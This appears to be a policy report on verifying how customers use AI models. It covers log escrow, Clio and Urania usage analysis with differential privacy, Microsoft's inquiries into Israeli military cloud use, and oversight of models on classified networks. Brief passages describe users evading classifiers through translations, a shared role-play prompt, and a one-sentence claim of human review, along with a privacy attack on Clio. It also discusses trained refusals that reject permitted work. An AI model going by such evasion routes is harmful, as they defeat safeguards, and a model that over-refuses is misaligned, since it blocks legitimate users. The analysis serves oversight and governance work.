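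The customer could still delete a log stored on its own machines. To detect this, the provider could keep a hash of each day's log, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. When the customer later produced the file, the provider would recompute the code and compare it with the stored one. A missing file would not prove a breach, but a contract could treat it as one.

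Escrow has drawbacks that the other options avoid. Encrypted personal data is still personal data under the GDPR, so the log needs a purpose and an expiry date. The parties have to agree in advance who may demand that the log be opened and on what evidence, and a court may order it opened anyway. The independent party becomes a target for hackers, and possibly for foreign governments. A bank might accept these terms in return for access to the best models. An air force would probably refuse to give any outsider a share of the key to its intelligence work, though it might accept a keyholder inside its own government, such as an inspector general.

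## Reporting usage in aggregate without exposing users

A provider can tell outsiders how people use its model without showing them any conversations. It counts the conversations on each subject while it still has the text, then releases only the totals. An air force or bank that would never share a key to its logs might accept this. But whatever hides one person in the totals also tends to hide a small group of people breaking a rule.

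### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, so that its analysts could study large numbers of conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
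2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts them into groups.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.
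6. Claude arranges thousands of narrow groups under a few dozen broad headings.

The analysis cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, a provider with 100 million conversations a day could analyse all of them for about $49,000 a day.

Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known subjects. Clio assigned 94 per cent of 19,476 ordinary conversations to the correct subject out of 20, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. For 19,488 conversations on harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, the figure was 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also made the test conversations worse. The lower figure is still the better guide for checking a use restriction.

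Anthropic tested privacy by having a separate Claude-based checker score material from 5,000 real conversations. The checker found private information in about 10 per cent of the conversations, 1.5 per cent of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions that analysts see.

Outside researchers' attempts to break these privacy protections have had mixed results. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted private medical facts from up to 65 per cent of the artificial chats they targeted, but from only 2 per cent when the copy used Claude models and analysed 100,000 chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users in data the company planned to publish, and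 failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not rule out their attack, which Anthropic considers impractical. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic built Clio, and Kairouz works at Google and helped design a competing system, Urania.

### Which customers the usage reports leave out

In 2025 Anthropic applied Clio to more than four million conversations to find out which economic tasks people use Claude for. Its Economic Index continues that work. The latest edition, *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), covers Claude's chat and Cowork products and Anthropic's own API, but not use through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock.

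In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic also let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study of about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

| Report | Use covered | Customers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clio study, 2024 | Claude.ai Free and Pro plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
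| Outside researchers' pilot, 2026 | Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork and Anthropic's own API | Customers using Claude through another company's cloud |

These exclusions matter a great deal for use restrictions, because businesses and governments are the organisations most likely to have negotiated one. Anthropic's newest usage study, released on 5 November, again drew on consumer sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

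The index breaks its figures down by country, which the 2024 version of Clio could not do. It divides each country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Uruguay scores 1.89, so its share of use is 89 per cent higher than its share of the working-age population; schoolwork is the most common use there, at 7.7 per cent of conversations (El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026)). In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard still showed data last updated on 26 June, so a sudden change in use could go unreported for months.

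### How Anthropic uses Clio to find misuse

When Anthropic looks for misuse, it switches off two of Clio's protections: the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can then trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts. These searches include some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

One search turned up many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Other searches exposed resellers and a set of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

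Clio also helps Anthropic find gaps in the classifiers that flag single requests. Analysts look for groups of conversations that Claude rates as worrying but the classifiers rarely flag. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexual material and flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

A regulator offered "a Clio report" should therefore ask which version it will get. The version used to find misuse exposes accounts to Anthropic's staff, while the version Anthropic uses for its publications removes small groups. Even the more intrusive version is limited, since Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

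### Differential privacy

The evidence that Clio protects privacy comes from testing, and a new attack could undermine it. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much the results can reveal about any one record. The reporting system adds random noise to its results so that nobody can be confident whether a particular record was in the data.

Let *x* be a set of records, *x′* the same set with one record added or removed, and *M* the method that turns records into a report. *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of reports *E*,

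Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which the example below sets to zero. If δ is zero and each person contributes one record, one person's presence can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. Applying this bound *k* times shows that the presence of *k* people can change the probability by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε).

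Suppose 40 people asked a model about anthrax last month, and Ana was one of them. The provider adds a random whole number *n* to the count before publishing it. With a common choice of noise, the probability of each *n* is

(1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|*n*|)

With ε = 1, the published figure is exactly right 46 per cent of the time and within two of the truth 93 per cent of the time. If the provider publishes 41 and Ana is in the data, the true count was 40 and the noise was +1, which has a probability of 17 per cent. If she isn't, the true count was 39 and the noise was +2, which has a probability of 6.3 per cent. The first probability is 2.7 (e^1) times the second. Someone who knew about the other 39 people and thought it 50:50 that Ana had asked would now think it 73 per cent likely.

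For a group of ten people, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which gives hardly any protection. Reducing ε to 0.1 would bring it back to 2.7, but the count would then typically be wrong by about 14.

Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, because their ε values add up. A provider that reported to a regulator every week with ε = 1 would reach a total of 52 in a year for anyone counted in every report. A treaty that required regular reports would need to limit the total ε over the whole period.

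### Urania and the accuracy it loses

Google researchers designed Urania to do a job like Clio's with this kind of guarantee (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The system adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group and again when it counts the group's members, and it skips groups that appear too small. For each sampled conversation, a language model then chooses up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description from only the most frequent keywords. That model never receives the conversations, so it can't copy a name or a phone number out of them.

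Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how closely its topics matched those from a simplified version of Clio. The totals below sum ε across the stages and ignore δ.

| Total ε | Most that one conversation can change a report's probability | Topic match |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0.907 |
| 17 | 24 million times | 0.723 |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.461 |
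| 8 | 3,000 times | 0.271 |
| 5 | 148 times | 0.078 |

At the strictest setting, which still allows a factor of 148, Urania loses nearly all the topics, and the number of groups falls to about 300, from about 3,700 at the loosest setting. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this loss to their method of choosing group centres, so a better method might lose less. The limits in the table are worst cases, and in a simple simulated attack Urania leaked less than the simplified Clio did. A language model that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's at least 62 per cent of the time but scored both very low.

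Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so someone with 50 conversations gets much less protection. Google has nevertheless used Urania to study what people ask its Nano Banana image generator to make (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

Google has also combined differential privacy with protected hardware, which hides data even from whoever operates the machine. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system where a language model analyses the text inside this hardware. The analyst can ask any question but receives only noisy counts. In an example from slides by Tandon (2026), the system releases the labels "reminder" and "business meeting" but withholds one about an encounter with an alien. It selects labels for release with ε = 1 for each user. This guarantee is much stronger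 than Urania's because it covers all of a person's conversations.

### Ten accounts and a national shift

A regulator usually wants to know whether a particular customer kept to a restriction, and published totals can't show this. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that its general usage research never analyses any specific customer's behaviour. At most, a regulator or treaty partner could see a change in the overall pattern of use.

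Suppose that ten accounts hold 400 conversations in a month about building a biological weapon, out of the provider's 100 million. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would contain one of the 400 on average. Analysing all the traffic would include all 400, but with a minimum group size of 1,000 accounts they still wouldn't appear as a group of their own. Clio might drop the group. Anthropic also combines some groups that are too small to publish, so the conversations could end up under a heading about microbiology.

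Lowering the minimum group size would expose innocent people in small groups. Anthropic intends to raise its minimums substantially, because the Imperial College researchers linked one group to a popular open-source project. Readers can also sometimes work out what a minimum hides. If a report on 100 conversations puts 70 per cent in one category and 29 per cent in another, and omits only one category, the reader knows that the omitted category holds the remaining conversation. Anthropic acknowledges this and treats it as a breach of privacy only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

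A count of conversations flagged by a classifier would not reveal the project either, because false alarms would far outnumber the project's conversations. A more useful figure would be the number of accounts that human reviewers had confirmed as misuse, published with noise at ε = 1 and no minimum. If they had confirmed all ten accounts, the published figure would fall between 7 and 13 about 97 per cent of the time. A regulator could then ask questions without having learned anyone's name, but the count would include only misuse the provider had already found.

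A large shift is easier to see. Suppose 500 accounts in one country use a model for military work in January, and 5,000 do in June. If the report omits categories with fewer than 1,000 accounts, this one is missing in January and appears in June. Adding noise of two or three accounts doesn't affect this. A treaty partner would have good reason to ask what changed.

An aggregate report of rising military use would not show whether the new users were choosing targets or translating manuals. The rise might not appear at all, because armed forces often use dedicated models or their own networks, which public usage reports don't cover. If a defence ministry moved its staff from personal accounts to a classified system, reported military use would fall even as actual use grew.

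A report could show a rise in requests for cyberattack code, but a popular new training course could have caused it.

### Choosing the categories and checking the result

Clio forms its groups from the data, but people still decide what to ask, which customers to include and how small a group may be. In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what data to share. Anthropic removed or altered between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups it reviewed in each study and told the researchers why. When a group described misuse, Anthropic withheld only the details of how users had evaded its safeguards. This arrangement seems reasonable for academic research, but a regulator could hardly let the company it is examining decide what to leave out.

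The categories can hide what people use a system for. None of the eight occupational groups that El Observador lists for Uruguay is military, so an engineer designing drones would probably count under architecture and engineering. Urania can describe a group only with words from its list. If that list included "biology" but not "pathogen", the description of a weapons project would read like a description of coursework.

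A badly worded question can also produce reports of problems that don't exist. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something, however minor, unless the question allows "nothing" as an answer. Claude also tends to choose alarming labels, such as "uncredentialed legal advice" for ordinary legal guidance in one of Anthropic's examples. Two runs on the same data can produce different groups, so a change in a group's size from one report to the next may not reflect a change in usage. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. A treaty could list these categories and the exact wording of each question in an annex.

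Errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. The pilot's researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

An inspector with permission to read a small random sample could do better. Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. A purely random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of the conversations in its sample, and an inspector looking for prohibited uses would want a similar mix.

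Where customers won't allow even that, protected hardware offers a partial check. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a design with an open-source architecture, so outsiders can study how it handles data. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running. A treaty partner could use this to confirm that the provider produced the report with the agreed questions and amount of noise, but not that it fed in all of its logs.

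## Investigating a military customer without reading its data

Published totals can't show whether a particular customer broke a restriction, so a provider that suspects one has to investigate it directly. Microsoft did this twice in 2025, when reports accused the Israeli military of using Microsoft's cloud for surveillance and targeting. Both times, investigators worked from business records, such as the bills, contracts and emails a supplier produces when selling a service, and did not open the military's files. The first inquiry found no breach. The second, which followed a damaging leak, led Microsoft to cut off some of the Israeli Ministry of Defense's storage and AI services.

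### The review of May 2025

Warning signs were public before the first inquiry ended. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report from February 2025, described internal Microsoft data on the Israeli military's account. In March 2024 the military used Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 the data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could check the results against its own targeting systems.

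On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft said it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

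The next allegation concerned Microsoft's own cloud, Azure. On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit similar to the NSA, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Unit 8200 had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data, including top secret material, to Azure. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its cloud archive to plan lethal airstrikes.

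Microsoft replied that it had never known of its services being used to surveil civilians, and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli army told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. The army's claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's May statement, which confirmed that the company sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

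### The second inquiry

Microsoft announced a formal review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consulting firm. The question was much narrower than in May, when the reviewers had looked for evidence of harm in Gaza or any breach of the terms and had little idea where to start. Covington had a named unit, a type of data and a country to look in, and Microsoft's standard terms prohibited the alleged use.

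Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees the interim result on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the investigators had examined records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled specified subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry but kept supplying other services, including cybersecurity.

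Neither Smith's message nor Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (2026) concludes that the ministry carried out mass surveillance. News reports were less careful. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review "had determined" that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. The company's narrower wording is a better starting point for anyone citing the case as proof of a breach.

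Microsoft also discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within the terms. The company has not disclosed how the ministry responded. In effect, Microsoft suspended service based on evidence the ministry had not satisfactorily explained. That standard seems reasonable for a supplier, which can restore a subscription if the customer later gives a good explanation, but it would be too weak for accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

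### What bills and emails can establish

A storage bill can show the subscription, the amount of data, the region and the dates, but not what the data contains. +972 Magazine equated the 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which implies about 58 megabytes an hour. The same space would hold about 400 million hours of audio at the standard digital quality of a landline call (64 kilobits a second), or about 5 million hours of high-definition drone video at 5 megabits a second.

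The total also could not show how much belonged to Unit 8200, as +972 Magazine acknowledged, because dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* put the intercepted calls at about 8,000 terabytes, a figure it attributed to the August investigation. Microsoft has not published its own figure.

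Charges for AI services can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the subscription that pays for the storage also pays to transcribe 100,000 hours of Arabic speech a month. Drone video and a test of Azure's security would then be poor explanations for the storage. But the ministry might have been transcribing broadcasts or the calls of a few thousand suspects, which need not be mass surveillance. The bill would not show whose speech it was or how the ministry had obtained it. The internal data that Mednick and colleagues examined showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools, but not which OpenAI models the military was using.

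Emails and meeting notes are better evidence of purpose, because customers have to explain what they need. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to know exactly what Unit 8200 was storing, but could easily guess once they heard that it was audio and that the unit's own servers were full. If somebody wrote those details down, an investigator could learn more from the note than from years of bills.

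Business records are much weaker evidence of targeting. Mednick and colleagues describe a process in which the military uses Azure to find useful details in a conversation, such as one person giving another directions, and then uses its own AI systems to pinpoint a location. One of those systems, Lavender, reportedly scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, partly from intercepted calls (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, 2026). The Israeli military says that its analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers. Microsoft's bills cover at most the search. To connect a stored call with an airstrike, an investigator would need the military's targeting records or a witness, and Covington had access only to Microsoft's side. In its final summary, Microsoft neither repeated nor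 withdrew its May finding about harm.

The method would do even less to enforce a ban on help with biological weapons. A few dozen dangerous questions might cost less than a dollar, and the customer would have no reason to discuss them with a sales team. An autonomous cyber operation could leave better evidence if the customer had asked the provider's engineers to help build the system. If the customer used an ordinary account, the only evidence would be charges for computing and tokens.

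### Why the first review missed it

Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. That explains only part of the failure, because the reporters also had Microsoft's internal documents, which the company could have read in May without opening customer files. Microsoft has not said whether its first reviewers overlooked these documents or read them and saw nothing wrong.

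Microsoft's staff in Israel may have told headquarters too little about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an internal review of the office's work with the defence establishment. Globes also reported that headquarters had examined whether the office was open enough about the ministry's use. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, which relays the report, adds that several managers in the office's government division had also left, and that headquarters had limited trust in the local team's dealings with the ministry. Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation and did not mention the departures in its final summary.

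If Globes is right, the interviews in the first review had an obvious weakness, because the employees who knew the most about the account also had the most to lose by describing it. Some of these employees had served in Unit 8200, according to an intelligence source quoted by +972 Magazine.

Security clearances can create a similar problem even when everyone is honest. An employee cleared to work on a military project may know what the customer is doing, but the law may forbid them to tell a manager in another country. Microsoft has not said that this happened, but it has promised to review how it oversees clearances in certain countries outside the United States, which suggests that Covington's work raised the issue.

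Leaks filled the gap. Microsoft employees could supply documents about the account, and people in Israeli intelligence could say what the archive was for. An earlier investigation, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, had also drawn on commercial records from the defence ministry. Outsiders can't question anonymous sources or check whether a leaker left out documents, so Covington's partial confirmation from company records makes the August report considerably more credible. But inspectors can't count on a leak when they need one. Employees who come forward risk their jobs and sometimes prosecution, and a lack of leaks about a military customer may only mean that the staff involved are more loyal.

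### The transfer out of Europe

The ministry may have started moving its data before Microsoft opened its second inquiry. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces EU privacy law on Microsoft. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the group submitted screenshots from whistleblowers that purport to show that Microsoft raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once, allowing the ministry to transfer huge surveillance files from Europe to Israel. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, the day after the articles appeared and eight days before Microsoft announced its review.

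The group argues that by doing this Microsoft concealed evidence from European regulators. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer had chosen to move it, and that the move "in no way impeded our investigation". In December the commission was still assessing the complaint.

Microsoft's answer is plausible for its own inquiry, because Covington was never going to listen to the recordings and the transfer left the bills and emails in place. The transfer would have added to those records, since a request to raise a limit is also a business record. But a Dutch or Irish authority might have had the legal power to seize the recordings and find out what they were, and it lost that chance when they left Europe.

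A provider would have trouble missing a transfer this large, since moving all 11,500 terabytes in eight days would take a sustained rate of about 133 gigabits a second. A contract could require the provider's legal department to approve any increase in transfer limits for an account that faces a specific public allegation. The customer would still get its data, but the delay would give a regulator time to seek a preservation order. A defence ministry would probably resist such a clause, since it might need to move its data quickly for legitimate reasons.

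The archive still seems to exist despite the suspension. Microsoft told The Irish Times that its investigation led the customer to store the data with another provider. Microsoft did not name the provider. Some reports do, but they describe only a plan, so they don't establish where the recordings are now.

| Question | Microsoft's own statements | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| What did the ministry store in the Netherlands? | Microsoft confirmed the storage but did not read the content | Recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, among other military data |
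| Did the military use the recordings to plan airstrikes? | "No evidence" of targeting or harm in May 2025; no finding in the final summary | Yes, according to three Israeli intelligence sources |
| Was Microsoft Israel open with headquarters? | No comment | Headquarters had doubts, according to Globes |
| Where did the data go? | To another provider | Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon Web Services, according to The Guardian's sources |

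### Customer privacy and the five follow-up measures

Human rights groups welcomed the suspension but wanted more. The day after Smith's announcement, six of them wrote to Microsoft asking it to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with other products. In May 2026 EFF, an American digital-rights group, joined four other organisations in asking the company to publish its findings. The summary that followed names the two kinds of evidence already disclosed in September but gives no amounts or dates.

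Microsoft cites its customers' privacy as the reason for not reading their content. The argument has some force, because a company willing to open a defence ministry's files over a newspaper report could do the same to a hospital or a law firm, and many customers would leave if they thought it might. But Microsoft also bases its ban on mass surveillance on privacy. The people on the recordings had not agreed to be recorded, and by not reading the ministry's content, Microsoft gave up the most direct way of finding out whether the ministry had violated their privacy.

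Microsoft could have investigated without reading all of the ministry's data. It could have asked the ministry to let an agreed inspector listen to a small random sample, or to list the file types and the legal orders under which it had collected the files. A refusal would have been a better-documented reason for suspending service than storage bills alone, though it would not have proved a breach.

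The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported on 5 June that the company planned to respond by changing its own procedures in five areas.

| Measure | Would it have helped with Unit 8200? |
|---|---|
| Stricter review before signing national security contracts | Only if the unit had been candid; Microsoft says it understood the work to be about cybersecurity |
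| Review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances in certain countries | Possibly, if clearances kept staff from reporting what they knew |
| Periodic reviews of how its policies apply as projects and political conditions change | Probably, because recorded use rose sharply during the war |
| More guidance for employees on acceptable use and on when to raise questions | Somewhat, if local staff did not realise that the project might break the terms |
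| An additional reporting channel, which accepts anonymous concerns | Possibly, if employees trusted it more than they trusted a journalist |

Periodic review is the most promising of these if Microsoft sets numerical thresholds for it. A rule requiring a new review whenever a military customer's storage doubled or its AI use rose tenfold would have applied to the Israeli military by March 2024, more than a year before the first review's results came out. Microsoft says it is re-examining what should trigger extra checks but has not published thresholds.

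The reporting channel has been open since autumn 2025. It could bring a concern to headquarters before a newspaper hears of it, although a cleared employee might still break the law by using the channel. None of the five measures would let anyone examine a customer's content, and none provides for an outsider to check Microsoft's conclusions. Microsoft plans to report on progress in its annual human rights report, which it writes itself.

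### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

The ministry had other suppliers. Israel's military also buys computing and AI from Google and Amazon through Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth $1.2 billion, according to Mednick and colleagues. JNS reported that some Israeli defence systems moved from Microsoft to Google and Amazon in the months before May 2026.

The Decoder reports that under Nimbus, the companies committed to building data centres in Israel to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft has no Nimbus contract and held much of the military's data in the Netherlands. In 2022, Israel's justice and finance ministries raised concerns that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over data, according to +972 Magazine.

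Google and Amazon also bill for storage and AI services, so either could run an inquiry like Covington's. Its value would depend on the contract, because a provider that had given up the right to suspend service could confirm a breach and still have to keep supplying the customer. An examiner should therefore read the suspension clauses first. The applicable use restriction may also differ. In February 2025 Google removed from its public ethics policy a commitment not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance.

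Microsoft has disclosed more about its dealings with the Israeli military than Google or Amazon. EFF wrote to Google and Amazon again after the September suspension because neither had given a substantive answer to the human rights concerns it had raised the year before. Amazon had not acknowledged the request.

Anthropic had a comparable warning sign, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. But Anthropic has far fewer business records to search than a cloud company that bills for every terabyte, and the Pentagon treated even an executive's reported question about one operation as a reason for distrust. Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli defence ministry suffered less damage. Globes expected the ministry to seek renewal of its main Microsoft contracts later in 2026, though probably on a smaller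 scale.

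## Checking use on customer-controlled and classified networks

Microsoft could at least consult its own bills and emails when it investigated the Israeli military, but a company whose model runs on a classified network may have little more than a contract and an invoice. How much the company can learn about the model's use depends mainly on who runs the model there.

### Four ways to run a model for a government

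Suppose an air force wants a model to summarise intelligence reports. It could buy a service that the provider runs in a government cloud, a group of data centres reserved for government customers. The provider then operates the model much as it does for the public, but if the work is classified, the log has to stay inside the secure cloud and only staff with security clearances can read it.

The air force could instead install the model in its own account with a cloud company. Air force administrators would decide what to log and when to install a new version. The cloud company would see how much computing power the machines were using and could switch them off, but the model's developer would have no access unless the air force granted it.

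A server on an air base would give the air force control of the hardware too. If the server has an outside connection, it can send the provider usage counts or classifier alerts and fetch updates, as far as the air force's firewall allows. On a disconnected network, somebody has to carry each update in on a disk. Classifiers can still run there, but one installed in January may miss an evasion method discovered in June until someone brings in a replacement.

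| Arrangement | Who holds the log | Who can update or disable the model | Do misuse classifiers run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run service in a government cloud | Provider, inside the secure cloud; the customer may keep a copy | Provider | Yes, and the provider can update them |
| Model in the customer's own cloud account | Customer | Customer; the cloud company could stop the machines | Only if the customer installs them and leaves them on |
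| Connected server on the customer's premises | Customer; the provider may receive counts or alerts | Customer; the provider too, if the contract and the firewall allow it | Possibly, with updates over the connection |
| Disconnected network | Customer | Customer | Only the version delivered, if the customer leaves it on |

These are defaults, and a product's description may not show which one applies. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, and cloud companies helped test each model. Even so, Anthropic could see no more of how Claude Gov was used than it could have on a disconnected network.

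### What Anthropic can see and change after delivery

The best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, in which the company had to explain what it could do to Claude once the Pentagon was running it. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, the company has no continuing access to a deployed model and cannot operate or read the systems that monitor it. It has no remote off switch, and its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change a running model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a March court filing that Anthropic "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", as quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

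Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the Pentagon runs the systems and was well placed to contradict it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, tried to do so in a declaration listing ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence, and the government also dropped its claim in the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. The company's account is therefore about as reliable as an interested party's evidence can be.

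Claude Gov produces one record that could help an inspector, a risk score that a monitoring tool gives to prompts. The tool cannot block requests or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. An inspector with access to the Pentagon's systems should ask for the scores early, and find out how long the Pentagon keeps them and whether anyone reviews them. High scores would need careful interpretation, because the Pentagon's version of the usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations that an ordinary misuse detector might well flag.

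According to its brief, Anthropic can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". In practice, that means training.

A deployed Claude model does not change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

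The D.C. Circuit nevertheless found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In his view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

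The point about updates is weak if the customer tests each new model and decides whether to install it. The point about training is stronger, because a trained refusal stays with the model even on a disconnected network, provided the customer cannot retrain the model. Trained refusals therefore suit restrictions such as a ban on help with biological weapons.

Training a model to refuse prohibited requests works much less well for a ban on autonomous weapons. A model asked to assess a target often cannot tell whether an officer will review its answer. If Anthropic trained the model to refuse whenever it was unsure, the model would reject a lot of permitted work. If Anthropic trained it to believe what the prompt said about human review, any user could get around the ban with one sentence claiming that an officer would review the answer. Either way, Anthropic would not learn that someone had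 tried to break the ban.

Trained refusals can also alarm the customer. In the California case, the government argued that undisclosed guardrails could endanger troops and civilians, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A provider could reduce this worry by listing the built-in refusals in the contract, so the customer could test for them before accepting the model. Tests can't cover every prompt, though, so some unexpected refusals would probably appear only in use.

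### Asking whether a model served in an operation

Press reports said that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela. A provider in Anthropic's position could not check such a report against its own logs. It would have to ask someone who knew, and Anthropic faced serious consequences merely over a question it reportedly asked.

An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a military software vendor that question. The California court's summary of Michael's account does not identify the operation, so it does not confirm the reports about Venezuela.

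It is also unclear what the executive wanted to know. The Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. According to MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit's opinion refers to a dispute over whether contractual restrictions barred the use. If that is right, the executive was asking a question that any company with a use restriction might need to ask.

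The Pentagon and its main contractor were alarmed and doubted whether Anthropic would leave its software running, according to a ruling quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

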